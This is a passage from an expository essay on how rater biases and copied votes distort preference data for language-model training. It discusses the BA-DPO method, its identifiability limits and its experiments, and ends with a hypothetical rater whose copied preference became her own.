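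Identities alone are enough to answer one part of the question. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, study raters who favour some feature of a response, such as length, regardless of quality. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. They give each rater $k$ a bias $\theta_k$ towards responses with the feature:

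$$P_k(1 \text{ chosen over } 2) = \sigma\bigl(r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k(d_1 - d_2)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. When both responses have it, or neither does, the bias cancels out.

Suppose three raters, choosing between a long response and a short one, would pick the long one 60%, 80% and 90% of the time. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20 in log-odds. The second rater's bias towards length is then 0.98 higher than the first's, and the third's is 0.81 higher than the second's. But the first rater could be unbiased, in which case the long response is better by 0.41, or the two responses could be equally good, in which case all three raters are biased towards length.

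Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Adding a constant to the reward of every response with the feature and subtracting it from every rater's bias leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Labels therefore determine how raters' biases differ, provided enough raters have judged the same pairs, but not the bias they all share.

The labels cannot settle how to attribute the shared part, so it has to be decided some other way. By default, the method assigns it to the raters, so the trained model shows the feature as often as the starting model. A developer can instead set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice.

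They tested the method on artificial data in which 60 simulated raters favoured responses signed with certain names. The starting model signed with a woman's name about half the time. After ordinary DPO, a small model did so 96% of the time, and after the adjusted method, 54% to 55%. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 and 0.98 for the two features tested. These correlations would be the same if every estimate were too high by the same amount, so they confirm only the part that the labels can determine. The adjusted method brought the rate back to nearly 50% because the starting model happened to be balanced. If the starting model had favoured women's names, the default method would have kept that preference.

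With real raters, nobody knows the right answer. The experiment on real raters used MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements by 227 identified annotators once ties are removed. When one response was at least one and a half times as long as the other, annotators chose the longer one about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the adjusted method removed about half of that increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it isn't clear whether removing half was too much or too little.

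The method can't distinguish copying from other causes of a shared bias. Annotators could share a bias towards length because they had copied one another, because their instructions praised thoroughness, or because they all liked long answers, and the estimates would be the same. The method also corrects only for features that the developer names in advance and can detect in the text.

The proof helps explain why randomising the display works. A long answer is long for every rater, so the effect of its length can always be mistaken for quality. If chance decides which answer appears to be ahead, the same answer is ahead for some raters and behind for others. Its reward is the same for both groups, so any difference in how they judge it has to come from the display.

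The same formula would still only approximate the effect of copied votes, because it assumes that a display favouring A and one favouring B shift the score gap equally far in opposite directions. In the copying example, one display raises the gap by 0.98 and the other lowers it by 1.25.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the shared bias, using a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased. For copying, the equivalent would be a sample of labels from people who had not seen anyone else's choices. They also recommend treating rater identities and estimates of individual bias as personal data, which limits how much detail a developer can responsibly publish.

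### When imitation leaves no trace

Grace, who copied a colleague's approach to dementia and later found her own reasons for it, would pass all these tests, and so would someone who had worked out the same view alone. Both would choose the comforting answer whether the screen showed votes for it, votes against it or no votes, and would choose that kind of answer again a month later and on new pairs. They would also revise their view if changing the subject turned out to distress patients more.

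No test of their present behaviour can tell them apart. Labels Grace gave before she worked in the care home might show that her preferences had changed, but not whether she had copied her colleague or been persuaded by her colleague's arguments. By most accounts of what makes a preference one's own, hers is now a value judgement however she acquired it.

The tests can also mistake a judgement for imitation. Suppose a rater is about to choose A when she sees that most people have chosen B. She rereads A, finds a wrong date she had overlooked, and chooses B. Her label depended on seeing the majority's choice, so the three-arm test counts it the same as a copied one. To tell the difference, the developer would have to ask her what changed her mind, then correct the date in A and see whether she switched back.
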